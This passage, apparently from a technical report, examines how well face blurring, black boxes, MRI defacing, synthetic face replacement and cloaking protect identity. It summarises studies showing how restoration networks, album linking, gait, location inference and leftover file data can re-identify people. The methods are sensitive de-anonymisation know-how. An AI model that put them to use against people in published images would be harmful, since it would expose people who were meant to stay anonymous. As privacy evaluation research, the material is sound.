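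Even an accurate restoration can match the wrong person. In one example from Zhai and colleagues, the restored face closely resembled the missing person, but so did somebody in the gallery.

People whose photos were not in the gallery were also at risk. Zhai and colleagues measured how far each restored face was from the original, with 0 meaning identical. The heavily blurred pictures scored 1.50, while restored faces averaged 0.71 for people in the gallery and 0.86 for people outside it whom the software correctly declared unknown. A database search would find no match for the second group, but relatives or colleagues might recognise their restored faces if someone published them.

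### How false matches add up

A false match rate of one in a million sounds negligible, but a search makes one comparison for every person in the gallery. Let N be the number of people in the gallery and p the false match rate per comparison. With N = 1,000,000 and p = 1/1,000,000, the average number of false matches per search is

N · p = 1

If the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one is

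1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%

The average of one false match holds even if the comparisons are not independent, but the 63% figure depends on independence. If some faces resemble many others, for example, false matches may be concentrated in fewer searches.

Revelio's results included about eight false matches in 97 searches of 6,084 people, or roughly one per 70,000 people searched, again assuming independence. In a gallery of a million people, the same threshold would produce about 14 false matches per search. An attacker would need a stricter threshold, which would also reject more of the people who are in the gallery.

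Police face searches can be far larger. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) reports that the tools US law enforcement uses give access to over 50 billion images. At a rate of one false match per million comparisons, searching all of them would produce over 50,000 false matches, though many would be repeated photos of the same people.

Wrong matches easily outnumber correct ones, even in the smaller gallery. Suppose an investigator runs 100 searches of a million people, using generated faces like those of the unmasked senators, and everyone the investigator is looking for is in the gallery. At the one-in-a-million threshold, the searches would find about 48 right people and 100 wrong ones, so only about a third of the matches would be correct. This assumes that generated faces produce no more false matches than real photos do, which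 Cooper and Farid did not test.

Failed anonymisation can expose the person in the picture. It can also lead people to accuse someone else, such as the gun shop owner in Missouri, who was not in the video and had no say in how it was edited. A publisher who defends a blur by arguing that any restored face would be an invention overlooks this second harm.

### What forensic examiners accept

Forensic examiners do work with enhanced images. Crime Scene Investigator Network's *Best Practices for Documenting Image Enhancement* calls enhancement an accepted practice, in use since the 1840s, and assumes that the examiner preserves the original. *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (2025), from SWGDE, a US working group on digital evidence, says that before admitting expert testimony, judges may consider whether anyone has tested the technique, whether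 it has a known error rate, and whether specialists generally accept it. In one case it cites, a federal court in Montana admitted enhanced stills in 2022 because they remained accurate reproductions of the original.

In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a Washington State court refused to admit an AI-enhanced video offered by the defence. According to Criminal Legal News, the prosecution's expert testified that the software had increased the number of pixels about 16-fold, adding and removing information. Ordinary enlargement also adds pixels, but it calculates them with a known formula, so another examiner can reproduce the result. Expert Witness Profiler reports that the defence failed to show that forensic video analysts accepted the AI technique.

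Investigators may still use generated faces to look for leads. NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026) calls for "extreme caution" when examiners use generative tools to prepare pictures for a face search, and says they must judge any possible match against the original picture. It warns that the processing can give the wrong people high scores or hide the right person. In one example, a search with a security camera picture returned the correct mugshot with a low score. After a generative tool sharpened the picture, the mugshot no longer appeared among the candidates.

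Even a face search with an unedited picture produces only a lead. The US Department of Justice advises police not to treat a search result as the sole basis for identifying someone or for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

Examiners can also report an incomplete result. Wang (2026), who works for a company in the field, discusses licence plates in *Beyond Blur* and argues that an examiner may report part of a plate or several possible readings, since forcing a complete one may go beyond the evidence. With a blurred face, this could mean describing the hairline and the shape of the jaw but leaving the eyes undescribed. Software that generates a portrait fills in every feature, drawing the eyes as sharply as the jaw.

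## What remains when the face or head is covered

If the editor saves only the blacked-out image, a solid box leaves no information about the covered area for restoration software to use. An attacker then has to rely on what is outside the box.

A small box leaves most of the face visible. In *How much of a face is a face*, software filled in the masked parts of 10,000 computer-generated portraits. The results matched the original pictures 98.87% of the time when the mask covered only the eyes, and 33.93% of the time when it covered the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth. Both figures overstate how well an attacker would usually do, because an attacker would rarely have the identical picture to compare. If the box covers the whole head, the attacker still has the body, the clothes, the surroundings and any other photos of the same person.

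### Recognising people whose heads are blacked out

A 2016 experiment by Oh and colleagues separates these clues from the face. It used albums from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with pictures of holidays, weddings, conferences and similar occasions. The test set contained about 13,000 appearances of 581 people. Roughly half of each person's appearances, about ten on average, were labelled with the person's name and served as the gallery. The software had to name the person in the others.

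For each appearance of a person, neural networks computed 17 sets of features from the head, the body and the whole scene. A simple classifier for each person then learned from the tagged photos which features identified them. Because Oh and colleagues retrained the networks for each kind of obfuscation, this was a parrot test.

They ran it in two versions. In one, the tagged and untagged photos mostly came from the same event, so people wore the same clothes in front of the same background. In the other, the photos came from different days. The table gives the share of people whom the software named correctly from a single photo:

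| Head | Same event | Another day |
|---|---|---|
| In clear view | 91.5% | 47.4% |
| Blurred | 86.7% | 28.8% |
| Blacked out | 80.9% | 14.7% |
| (Always naming the most frequent person) | 1.04% | 4.65% |

When the photos came from the same event, blacking out the entire head reduced the software's accuracy by only about a ninth, because clothing still helped identify people. A wedding guest, for example, is usually the only one in a particular green dress. When the photos came from different days, people were wearing different clothes, and blacking out the head reduced accuracy by more than two thirds.

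The effect of retraining fits the idea that a black box removes information that a blur leaves. Training on blurred heads raised the score for blurred heads on another day from 23.5% to 28.8%. Training on blacked-out heads raised theirs only from 14.0% to 14.7%, presumably because the box left nothing to learn from.

Even when the attacker had an average of only 1.25 tagged photos per person, the software identified 57.3% of people with blacked-out heads in photos from the same event.

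These single-photo figures come from a smaller set that Oh and colleagues used while developing the system. That set had 366 people for the same-event test but only 65 for the other test, so the figures in the right-hand column are fairly rough.

### How one uncovered photo exposes a covered one

Suppose a woman in a green dress asks for her head to be blacked out in one wedding photo. Her tagged photos are all from other days and show other clothes, so software that looks only at the covered photo has little to identify her by. But the same album contains a second, untagged photo of her in the green dress with her face visible. The software can match that face to her tagged photos and the dress to the covered photo, and so identify her in both wedding photos.

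Oh and colleagues built this into their full system. A second network looked at the head and body in two appearances from the same album and estimated the probability that they belonged to one person. The system then searched for the set of names that gave the highest value of

(1/|V|) Σ φ(Yᵢ | Xᵢ) + (α/|E|) Σ [Yᵢ = Yⱼ] ψ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

The first sum runs over all |V| appearances, and φ measures how well the name Yᵢ fits the appearance Xᵢ taken alone. The second sum runs over the |E| pairs that the system compares. The square bracket is 1 if both members of a pair get the same name and 0 otherwise, and ψ is the estimated probability that they are the same person. The researchers set α, the weight of the pairs, to 100. A set of names scores well if each name fits its appearance and if people who look alike within an album share a name.

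When the system counted every pair, including bad links, accuracy for a blacked-out head at the same event fell from 80.9% to 47.3%. The system worked once the researchers dropped pairs with a probability below one half.

With this filter, linking raised accuracy on another day from 14.7% to 39.2% when the person's head was hidden in only one photo, but to only 17.8% when it was hidden in all of them. On the larger test set of 199 people photographed on different days, linking raised accuracy from 19.6% to 35.0% with the head hidden in one photo and to 23.9% with it hidden in all.

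Here are the full system's results on the test set:

| The person's heads | Same event | Another day |
|---|---|---|
| All in clear view | 86.4% | 51.1% |
| All blurred | 79.2% | 36.0% |
| All blacked out | 71.3% | 23.9% |
| (Always naming the most frequent person) | 0.78% | 1.97% |

Oh and colleagues concluded that hiding heads has limited effect when tagged photos from the same event exist, and that across events only blacking out every head "seems truly effective". That is fair as a comparison, since blacking out heads more than halved the accuracy, but it is a generous description of the remaining 23.9%. The software still named nearly one in four people whose heads were blacked out, 12 times the rate for guessing. They also point out that people are better off having no tagged photos from the event than having their heads blacked out in every photo. In the table, accuracy was 51.1% for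 visible heads when the tagged photos came from another day, and 71.3% for hidden heads when they came from the same event.

Everyone in the test was in the gallery, and when the photos came from the same event, some of the software's success must have come from recognising the party rather than the guest. Neither fact protects a guest whose friends have posted tagged photos of the party, but both make the 71.3% a poor guide to the risk for a stranger photographed once in the street. However, Oh and colleagues call their results a lower bound because they ignored the dates, locations and comments attached to the photos. Their networks also used a 2012 design that later ones have surpassed.

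### Clothes, build and gait

Person re-identification software, which finds the same person in footage from different cameras, had to work without faces from the start because surveillance cameras often don't capture a usable one. *MIRAGE* (2026), which deals with bystanders filmed by smart glasses, distinguishes systems that compare clothing, body shape and posture from systems that compare gait and can recognize people even after they change clothes.

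Such software can do better than face recognition when the face is hard to see. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) compared a whole-body network with the face recogniser ArcFace on pictures of people in clothing that often covers part of the face. The whole-body network was more accurate, and combining its results with ArcFace's made accuracy slightly worse than using the body alone.

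In *Generative Video Anonymization*, Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of recogniser on 50 video clips, treating each clip as one person. They took pictures of the person from the first 40% of a clip and searched for a match among pictures from the last 40% of all the clips. On the original videos, the software picked the right clip 95% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. A high score is expected because people's clothes and location stay the same within a clip, as in the same-event test by Oh and colleagues.

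More interesting is what was left after they replaced every person, from head to toe, with a generated one of a different age, build and skin tone, in different clothes. They searched these altered clips with pictures from the originals:

| What the recogniser compares | Right clip found after replacement |
|---|---|
| General appearance | 24.5% |
| Appearance, trained to ignore clothing | 19.5% |
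| Face | 4.9% |
| Gait | 42.6% |

An evaluator who tested only face recognition would have seen 4.9% and been satisfied. Gait remained the most identifiable trait because the software kept each person's movements and outline so the video would still show the same action. A black box over the head changes neither, so it should protect even less against gait recognition.

The 42.6% figure probably overstates how well gait identifies people. Chen and colleagues compared the first half of each clip with the second half. Someone who is dancing or filmed from the left throughout a clip will have a similar outline in both halves, so the recogniser may have matched the activity or the camera angle rather than the gait. With at most 50 clips, the margin of error is also about 14 percentage points either way.

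*StablePrivacy* (2026) describes a similar replacement method and tests it on MARS, a large collection of pedestrian videos. Two versions of a gait recogniser found the right person 24.7% and 22.4% of the time in the untouched videos, and about 13% of the time after replacement. Even in the untouched videos, gait was therefore a much weaker clue than it seemed in the other test. Neither version had trained on altered videos, so the 13% is only what an unprepared attacker would get.

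### What the surroundings reveal

All these attacks need a gallery with other pictures of the person. Multimodal models, the kind of AI behind chatbots that accept pictures, can instead draw conclusions from a single photo by reasoning about its contents. According to *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), such models have inferred private attributes with 76.4% accuracy from photos with no people in them.

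Location is the best-measured example. The same paper reports that o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, named the right metropolitan area for 99% of users' photos in one test by combining clues such as street layout and building style. Its median error was 5.46 km. On photos of people at private homes, when o3 could search the web and zoom in, the median error fell to 1.09 km. *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, without any location data stored in the file, placed 40.2% of test photos within half a kilometre of where they were taken.

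A place is not a name, but it can shorten the list of candidates enormously. In a district with 5,000 residents per square kilometre, a circle with a radius of 0.5 km contains

π · 0.5² · 5,000 ≈ 3,900

people. Picking one of them takes about 12 bits, compared with 33 for everyone on Earth, so the location has supplied about 21. Sex, approximate age and build may be visible below the black box and shorten the list further. Hanisch and colleagues call such traits soft biometrics, which are too common to identify anyone individually but can do so in combination.

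This calculation assumes that the person lives where the photo was taken, which may not be true of a tourist on a beach. Gemini's guess also fell outside the half-kilometre circle for about 60% of the photos, and an attacker with a single picture may be unable to tell whether the guess is right.

Other people in the picture can also help identify someone whose head is covered. Jin and colleagues list social relationships among the things models can infer from clues such as posture, closeness and a shared activity. If a model infers that a woman with a blacked-out head is the wife of the man beside her, and his face is visible, an attacker needs little else to identify her.

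Several photos of a person can reveal more than any single one. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) introduced a dataset of 2,510 pictures, ten from each of 251 people, to study how well models can profile someone from patterns across ordinary photos. One picture of a kitchen window or a running route may be harmless, but ten can show where a person lives and when they leave the house.

Jin and colleagues tried to make photos harder to locate. They had a model list the details that could reveal where a photo was taken, replaced the ones the user selected, and then asked the model again. They had to repeat the question because the model tended to mention only the most obvious clues at first. The method cut the share of photos located to within half a kilometre from 40.2% to 14.6%.

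These experiments measured how well models can infer places, attributes and relationships. None measured how often a model can name a person whose head is covered. How much the inferred details help an attacker identify someone depends on what else the attacker can look up.

### Brain scans with the face removed

Medical researchers have tested face removal more thoroughly than almost anyone else because brain scans can reveal a person's face. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of the head records the skin as well as the brain, so software can turn it into a three-dimensional model of the face. Research groups share thousands of these scans along with diagnoses and genetic data. Before publishing them, many groups run "defacing" software, which deletes the part of the scan that contains the face.

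Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2021), in *Changing the face of neuroimaging research*, photographed 157 volunteers who had also been scanned. They trained face recognition software on pictures of the faces rendered from the scans, then gave it the photographs. It matched 97% of the scans to the right person when the faces were intact. It still matched 28% to 38% when the scans had been defaced with three popular programs, where guessing would give 0.6%.

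*Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* (Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack, 2024) explains the second result. When the software worked directly on the defaced scans, it matched only 3% to 10%, mostly those where the defacing program had left part of the face behind. In the example that Schwarz and colleagues published, one program had missed the eyes and part of the nose. The match rate rose to between 28% and 38% only after the researchers had filled the hole with an average face.

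This is the opposite of the eye bar result, where invented features made matching worse. A likely explanation is that recognition software has to find a face before it can compare one, and the average face let it do that and then use what remained of the real head. Whether filling in helps an attacker therefore depends on how the image was edited.

In *Pitfalls of defacing whole-head MRI*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on scans of 180 people to generate the missing face from the rest of the head. They tested the models on 484 other people, all but 15 of them from a different collection. For four common defacing programs, the generated faces were significantly closer to the real ones than an average face, which is the crudest possible replacement. Gao and colleagues describe the generated faces as closely resembling the originals.

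However, they measured the distance between the surfaces of the two faces and did not try to match the generated faces to photographs, so their experiment gives no re-identification rate. Being closer than the average face is also a weak test, because a model that got only the width of the jaw and the slope of the forehead right would pass it. The result makes it plausible that filling in a generated face would give a higher re-identification rate than the 28% to 38% that Schwarz and colleagues got with an average face, but does not prove it.

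The models failed on skull-stripped scans, which contain only the brain. In *Red Teaming mri_reface*, some of the same researchers (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later tested a program that replaces the face with an average one instead of leaving a hole. They tried three increasingly elaborate attacks on 469 scans, including one with a model trained specially for the purpose, but the faces they got were no closer to the originals than the average face was. It seems hard to tell exactly where the artificial part ends, and leftovers of it mislead the model.

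Schwarz, who developed mri_reface, is one of the authors, so an independent attempt would be welcome. Recognition software may also match a face even if nobody can restore it. In the 2021 experiment, it matched about 30% of the scans that mri_reface had processed.

Jwa and colleagues had already replied to the photo-matching experiments in 2024. They argued that picking one of 157 volunteers is far easier than picking one person out of a city. No collection of scans and photographs is large enough to test this, so they simulated it. They gave each imaginary person 1,000 random features, added noise until a simple matching program did as well as the real software had done among 157 people, and then increased the number of candidates:

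| Candidates | Defaced scan | Defaced scan, filled in |
|---|---|---|
| 157 | 9.6% | 37.6% |
| 6,500 | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| 70,000 | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 865,000 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

The bottom row corresponds to all adults aged 20 to 49 in the Pittsburgh area. Shared scans often come with age, sex and race, so a search can be narrowed to a smaller group, such as the 6,500 Black women aged 25 to 29 among those adults. Jwa and colleagues call the 8.6% concerning.

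Their argument is right about an attacker who finds a scan and wants to know whose it is. It is much less reassuring about an attacker who already knows that a neighbour or an employee took part in the study, which is the case Schwarz and colleagues had in mind. This attacker compares a photo of that person with the study's scans, of which there may well be only 157. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop on Medical Image De-identification* also notes that finding a known person among a study's scans is notably easier than finding an unknown scan's owner among the world's population. The simulated features are another weakness, because real faces don't vary like 1,000 independent random numbers.

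In November 2026 a panel of brain imaging specialists, including Jwa, published *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026). The panel rated untouched scans 4 out of 5 for the likelihood that somebody could identify the person scanned, and defaced scans 2 out of 5. It advised removing the face rather than blurring it, because deblurring could bring the face back. These are opinions from researchers whose field depends on sharing data, but the panel also considered an argument against its own position. It rated defaced scans 4 out of 5 for "singling out", meaning that an expert could recognise two scans as coming from the same person without knowing who that is.

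After the face is removed from an MRI scan, the brain itself can still identify the person. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, report that earlier work by Bajar tested four defacing methods and still matched 66% to 73% of people by comparing their brains. Their new experiment compared only embeddings, computed from the scans by neural networks that nobody had trained to identify people. With the most revealing network, the closest embedding belonged to another scan of the same person more than 90% of the time among 150 people, and in a group of 69 the best result was 99%. Sharma, Pölönen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures*, linked skull-stripped scans across collections using standard measures of image similarity, without any training.

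To get a name this way, the attacker needs another, named scan of the same brain. Pernet and colleagues consider the risk low for people without visible abnormalities because hardly any named scans are public. That argument is reasonable for attackers who have only public scans, but it doesn't apply to a hospital that has the participant's scan on file, and it would weaken if a large collection of named scans leaked.

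### Boxes that leave the picture in the file

So far the covered pixels were really gone. Some software only appears to delete them, and then none of the cleverness above is necessary.

A common mistake is to paint over a face with a tool that is slightly transparent, as highlighters in phone editors often are. If a black stroke has an opacity of a (from 0 to 1) and the original pixel had the brightness y, the result is

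(1 − a) · y

After one black brush stroke at 90% opacity, two patches of skin that differed by 100 grey levels still differ by 10. The area looks black to a viewer, but the whole face is still there at a tenth of its contrast. A second stroke reduces the difference to 1 level and a third to 0.1, which rounding erases. The number of strokes needed depends on the opacity, which the user often can't see, so a fully opaque shape is the only sensible choice.

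Even an opaque box may be a separate object on top of an intact picture. Layered image editors save it this way in their own file formats, and so do many programs that draw shapes on PDF pages. Anyone who opens such a file in a suitable editor can move the box aside. Office programs may also keep the hidden parts of a cropped picture in the document so that the author can undo the crop.

Cameras store a small preview, or thumbnail, inside the photo file. If an editing program changes the main picture but doesn't update the thumbnail, the file still contains a small copy of the original. The thumbnail may be only 160 pixels wide, but a face that fills much of the frame can be recognisable at that size.

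The aCropalypse flaw, which Simon Aarons and David Buchanan disclosed in March 2023, could expose parts of a screenshot that the user had properly cropped out. The screenshot editor on Google's Pixel phones saved the cropped picture over the original file but did not shorten the file to fit. If the new picture took up less space, the end of the old one stayed in the file after it. Ordinary viewers stop reading where the new picture ends, so nobody noticed for about five years. Aarons and Buchanan showed that software could often rebuild the lower part of the original screenshot from the leftover data. Microsoft's Snipping Tool for Windows 11 had much the same flaw.

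Both companies fixed their editors that month, but an update can't repair files people have already sent. Whether an old screenshot is still exposed depends partly on where its owner posted it. Some websites recompress every upload, which discards the leftover data, while others pass on the file unchanged.

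## Testing synthetic faces, formal guarantees and invisible cloaks

An opaque box permanently destroys the face it covers, including the expression, gaze and apparent age, which a documentary or a medical journal may need. Researchers have proposed many replacements for blur that aim to hide the identity and keep the rest. Some have a mathematical guarantee and others have very low recognition scores, but most of those scores come from naive tests.

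### k-Same: giving ten people one face

Newton, Sweeney and Malin, who introduced the parrot test, also proposed k-Same, an algorithm with a known limit on how badly it can fail. It takes a portrait, finds the k − 1 portraits most like it, and replaces each of the k with their average. It then repeats the process with the remaining portraits.

With k = 10, a collection of 200 portraits becomes 20 averaged faces, each of which appears ten times. If an attacker uses software to match these faces with the 200 clear portraits, all ten copies of a face get the same name because they are identical, and that name can be right for only one of the ten people. The attacker can therefore identify at most 20 of the 200 people, which is 10%, or 1 in k. Retraining the software cannot raise this limit, which is still 20 times the 0.5% success rate of blind guessing.

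The argument works only if each person appears in the collection once. If the collection contains ten photos of a woman called Maria, the nine portraits most like any one of them may well be her other nine, and the average of all ten will still look like her. It may even be easier to recognise than a snapshot, since averaging evens out the lighting. The software can avoid this by using photos of nine other people, but it will generally mix a second photo of Maria with a different nine. An attacker who can tell that both resulting pictures show the same woman, perhaps from her coat, and can work out who went into each mixture can then identify Maria as the only person in both.

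Todt and colleagues add that the guarantee no longer holds if anyone adds photos or people after the first run. In their tests, they therefore blended each photo with the most similar faces from a separate pool of 200 people. This works with any number of photos, but it loses the 1-in-k limit because the other faces in each blend belong to people outside the gallery, so the software cannot choose their names by mistake.

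Todt and colleagues tested one version that averages the pixels and another that averages the faces' Eigenfaces descriptions. Both still protected identity well. They were among the four edits on which restoration never brought recognition above 15%, although a parrot test did better against the second version.

### What differential privacy guarantees about a picture

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard that statisticians use when they publish figures about groups of people. A random edit M satisfies it if, for any two neighbouring inputs x and x′ and any set S of possible results,

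Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε and δ are both close to 0, someone who sees the result can hardly tell which of two neighbouring inputs produced it. The protection this gives depends on which inputs count as neighbours. For a table of patients, neighbours are usually two versions that differ by one patient, so the published figures reveal almost nothing about any individual.

The proof for DP Snow, the edit that turns random pixels grey, treats two images as neighbours if they differ in a single pixel, as Todt and colleagues point out. If the edit greys out half the pixels, it hides the pixel in question half the time. Otherwise the pixel stays visible. This satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.5. If the two images differ in m pixels, the edit has to hit all m of them to hide the difference, and the guarantee weakens to

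δ = 1 − 0.5^m

which is already 0.999 for ten pixels. Portraits of two different people differ in nearly all of their 50,176 pixels, so for telling people apart δ is practically 1. An unedited photograph also satisfies the definition with δ = 1. It is no surprise, then, that restoration worked so well on DP Snow.

Another method, DP Pix, pixelates the picture and adds random noise to each block. The noise has to be as large as the biggest difference between the pixelated versions of two neighbouring images, divided by ε. With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, turning one black pixel white raises the block's average by 255/256, or about one grey level. At ε = 1, noise of about one level per block is therefore enough to protect a pixel, and nobody would notice it. To protect a whole face, the noise would have to cover a change of up to 255 levels in each of 196 blocks, or about 50,000 levels. Adding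 that much noise to every block would leave nothing of the picture. A designer can choose a definition of neighbours between these two, such as images that differ in a few dozen pixels, but no number of pixels corresponds to a change of person.

Noisy methods can still work. DP Samp, which resisted restoration well, keeps a random sample of pixels from each group of similar colours and fills in the rest by interpolation. But only the test could show this, since DP Snow had a formal guarantee too. (Todt and colleagues adapted some of these methods from greyscale to colour and concede that this may have weakened them.)

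A guarantee about people would have to treat portraits of two different people as neighbours. IdentityDP, which Celona, Bianco and Schettini (2026) review in *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism*, combines differential privacy with a neural network that generates faces. It adds noise to the numbers that describe a person's identity, which is closer to what a publisher needs than adding noise to pixels. The guarantee still does not cover identifying features that reach the new face by another route, such as the hairline or the shape of the jaw.

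### Two ways of making a new face

DeepPrivacy removes the face from a picture before passing the rest to its network, along with seven points marking the eyes, ears, nose and shoulders. The network then generates a new face to fill the hole. Because it never receives the original face, it cannot copy details such as a scar or an eyelid. Rosberg and colleagues group CIAGAN with DeepPrivacy and note that CIAGAN can draw only on a fixed set of identities. Both programs lose much of the original expression because their networks have to infer it.

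Most newer methods alter the original face instead. They keep the expression, gaze and lighting much better, but their networks process everything they are supposed to hide, and traces of it may end up in the new face.

Kung, Varanka and colleagues (2025), in *NullFace*, do this with a ready-made diffusion model. The software first runs the model in reverse to find the noise from which it would have generated the photo. It then generates the picture again from that noise while steering away from the person's identity. At each step it combines two estimates of the noise still in the picture x:

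n = λ · f(x, c) + (1 − λ) · f(x, ∅)

Here f is the network, c is a face embedding, ∅ means no embedding, and λ controls how strongly the embedding steers the result. NullFace reverses the sign of every number in the person's embedding and sets λ to 10, which pulls the picture towards a sort of opposite face. *Reverse Personalization*, by Kung, Varanka and Sebe, leaves the embedding unchanged and sets λ to −10, which pushes the picture away from the face the embedding describes.

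They compared both methods with earlier ones on portraits of 4,500 people from each of two collections, CelebA-HQ and FFHQ, a set of photos from Flickr. Two recognition networks, AdaFace and SwinFace, tried to link each new face to the original. Neither was the network that had supplied the embeddings, which would have been an unfair test. These are the results for FFHQ:

| Method | How it makes the new face | Linked by AdaFace | Linked by SwinFace |
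|---|---|---|---|
| NullFace | Alters the original | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| RiDDLE | Alters the original | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| DeepPrivacy2 | Fills a hole | 1.9% | 6.6% |
| Reverse Personalization | Alters the original | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| LDFA | Fills a hole | 11.4% | 21.0% |
| FAMS | Alters the original | 13.9% | 24.1% |

On CelebA-HQ, the identification rates for Reverse Personalization were 0.8% and 2.6%. SwinFace identified more people than AdaFace with every method, sometimes four times as many. LDFA's high rates are odd for a method that removes the face and generates a new one in its place. In *NullFace*, a general-purpose program that also repainted the whole face left at most 0.1% of people identifiable, so LDFA may have missed part of the face in some photos.

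All these figures come from naive recognition, without any attempt to restore the originals first. *Reverse Personalization* does include a recovery test, in which the researchers applied their own method to the altered faces to see if a second pass would undo the first. SwinFace linked 4.1% of the results to the originals, slightly fewer than before, and the researchers conclude that nobody can restore the original identity this way. That conclusion is fair for this attack, but an attacker would more likely train a restoration network on pairs of original and altered faces, as Todt and colleagues did.

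### Restoring the original from an altered face

Rosberg and colleagues ran that attack not only on the five methods mentioned earlier but also on RiDDLE and their own method, HYDRO. The table gives the share of restored faces from videos that software matched to the right person, averaged over five recognisers, at two thresholds:

| Method | One false match in 1,000 comparisons | One in 100,000 |
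|---|---|---|
| FIT | 100% | 97% |
| G2Face | 100% | 89% |
| FaceDancer | 99% | 87% |
| SimSwap | 97% | 79% |
| FIVA | 94% | 72% |
| RiDDLE | 47% | 17% |
| HYDRO | 8% | 2% |

The new faces looked like other people to viewers and to software, yet most still contained enough of the original face for a trained network to restore it. Results also varied widely between recognisers, which the averages don't show. At the stricter threshold, FaceNet matched 4% of the faces restored from FIVA and AdaFace matched 94%, so an evaluator who had used only FaceNet would have concluded that restoration hardly works.

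To remove such traces, HYDRO adds a little random noise after altering the face, then cleans up the result with a diffusion model. The attacker's network had trained on HYDRO's finished pictures, so the low rates are not due to a mismatch between training and test. In the researchers' examples, restoration produced a match when they left out the noise step.

They also argue that recovering the altered face exactly would require the random noise, which an attacker does not have. That is true, but identifying someone doesn't require exact recovery. The networks in *Fantômas* didn't have the random values behind Gaussian noise either, and they still restored faces well enough for recognition. The 8% figure is therefore better evidence than this argument. It comes from HYDRO's designers and covers only one kind of attack, so an outside test with a retrained recogniser would be useful.

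*GAN-Invert* (Kashyap and Ali, 2026) attacked ten methods, including two that add make-up, several that separate identity from other features, and two that use a password. The attacker knew which method had produced a picture but not the password or settings, so they ran the method on public portraits and trained a network on the resulting pairs. Unlike the network in *Fantômas*, this one also learned to reproduce the original's embedding, so training directly rewarded restoring the identity as well as the look.

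The people in the test did not appear in the training photos. The gallery held pictures of 1,000 people, including other pictures of those in the test. Recognition software found the right person for about 20% of the protected pictures and for 87% to 89% of the restored ones, depending on the recogniser. Even against the most effective protection method, it found the right person for 75% of the restored pictures. With 5,000 people in the gallery, accuracy fell by about 13% on average. Training took about five hours per method on a single graphics card, so the computing required will deter few attackers.

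The starting figure of 20% is 200 times chance, which is little protection. It was that high because Kashyap and Ali, to compare the methods fairly, set the strength of each so that software could still read age, sex, race and emotion with about 89% accuracy. At stronger settings, restoration might have recovered less. Some of the ten methods aim mainly to hide a face from human viewers, and for those the restored picture is stronger evidence of failure than the recognition score.

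Kashyap and Ali also claim to prove that a network can reverse any edit of limited strength with an error as small as one likes, but this is not true in general. Rounding every pixel to the nearest multiple of ten changes no value by more than five grey levels, yet no network can tell apart two photos that round to the same picture. The proof treats a small difference between such photos as if it were zero. In their own experiments, they describe restoration as unstable once the embedding of the protected face is far enough from the original's. Their work suggests only that a face is usually recoverable after an edit that changes it a little.

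The ten methods did not include DeepPrivacy, CIAGAN, NullFace, Reverse Personalization or HYDRO. The naive rates for NullFace and Reverse Personalization are therefore weak evidence, especially because both methods rebuild the picture from noise they computed from the original photo.

### Faces that a key can bring back

Some methods let an authorised person restore the original. The police might need a face from security camera footage later, for example, or a court might need to confirm who gave a recorded statement. Labarbarie, Itier and Puech (2025), in *Secure and Reversible Face Anonymization with Diffusion Models*, convert the photo into noise z with a diffusion model and use a secret key to generate a list r of plus and minus ones. They multiply the two, position by position, and generate a new face from the result:

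z′ = r · z

Multiplying by r a second time restores z, because each entry of r squared is 1. The wrong key produces another realistic face, which matches neither the original picture nor the published one.

They tested this on 1,600 pairs of photos with three recognisers, at a threshold of one false match in 1,000. The recognisers matched 91% to nearly 100% of the clear photos, under 1% of the altered ones, and 39%, 71% and 70% of those restored with the right key. Even someone with the right key therefore cannot recover many of the identities, which would be a serious drawback in a criminal case. With a single wrong bit in the key, recovery failed completely.

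Other methods did worse. Even with the right password, RiDDLE restored almost no faces unless the user had also stored extra data when altering them. G2Face hides the original face inside the new picture and needs no key, so anyone with the software can restore it. This probably explains why Rosberg and colleagues could recover nearly every face G2Face had altered.

A reversible method has to leave the identity in the published file or store it somewhere else, and a solid box avoids both risks. The keys that reverse the method can leak, employees can leave with them, and a government may demand them. One leaked key may expose every picture its owner published with it.

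An attacker may not need the password, either. Kashyap and Ali trained restoration networks on pictures made with their own passwords, and the networks also worked on pictures made with unknown ones. Recognition software identified 80% to 83% of the faces restored from RiDDLE and about 92% of those from Identity Transformers, another password method. These rates are far higher than Labarbarie and colleagues found for faces restored with the correct password, although the two tests used different photos, settings and matching rules.

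Labarbarie and colleagues tried wrong keys, which is the counterpart of a naive test because it shows only that an attacker cannot misuse the official recovery procedure. Their method should also be tested against a trained attack, because the key changes only the signs of the numbers in z, and anyone can estimate their sizes by running the public diffusion model on the published face. The scrambling scheme that Hao and colleagues broke also hid only the signs. Sizes may reveal much less about a face in diffusion noise than in a JPEG file, but this needs to be tested.

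An organisation that will need the original image later can keep it in an encrypted file and publish a picture that contains none of the face. The organisation must still protect the key, but an attacker who has only the published picture has nothing to decrypt.

### Invisible cloaks

Fawkes, which Shan, Wenger and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in 2020, is designed to corrupt the galleries that companies build from photos they collect on the web. It changes a photo's appearance so little that friends can still recognise the person, which means it can't hide a protester or a witness from human viewers.

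The software picks a photo t of somebody else and looks for a small change d to the user's photo x that minimises

‖E(x + d) − E(t)‖

where E computes the embedding and a limit on d keeps the change hard to see. If a company collects only such "cloaked" photos of a woman, it stores embeddings that resemble another person's. A later, clear photo of her from a security camera should then fail to match. Shan and colleagues reported that this protected users more than 95% of the time, and that it worked every time against the services of Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Megvii.

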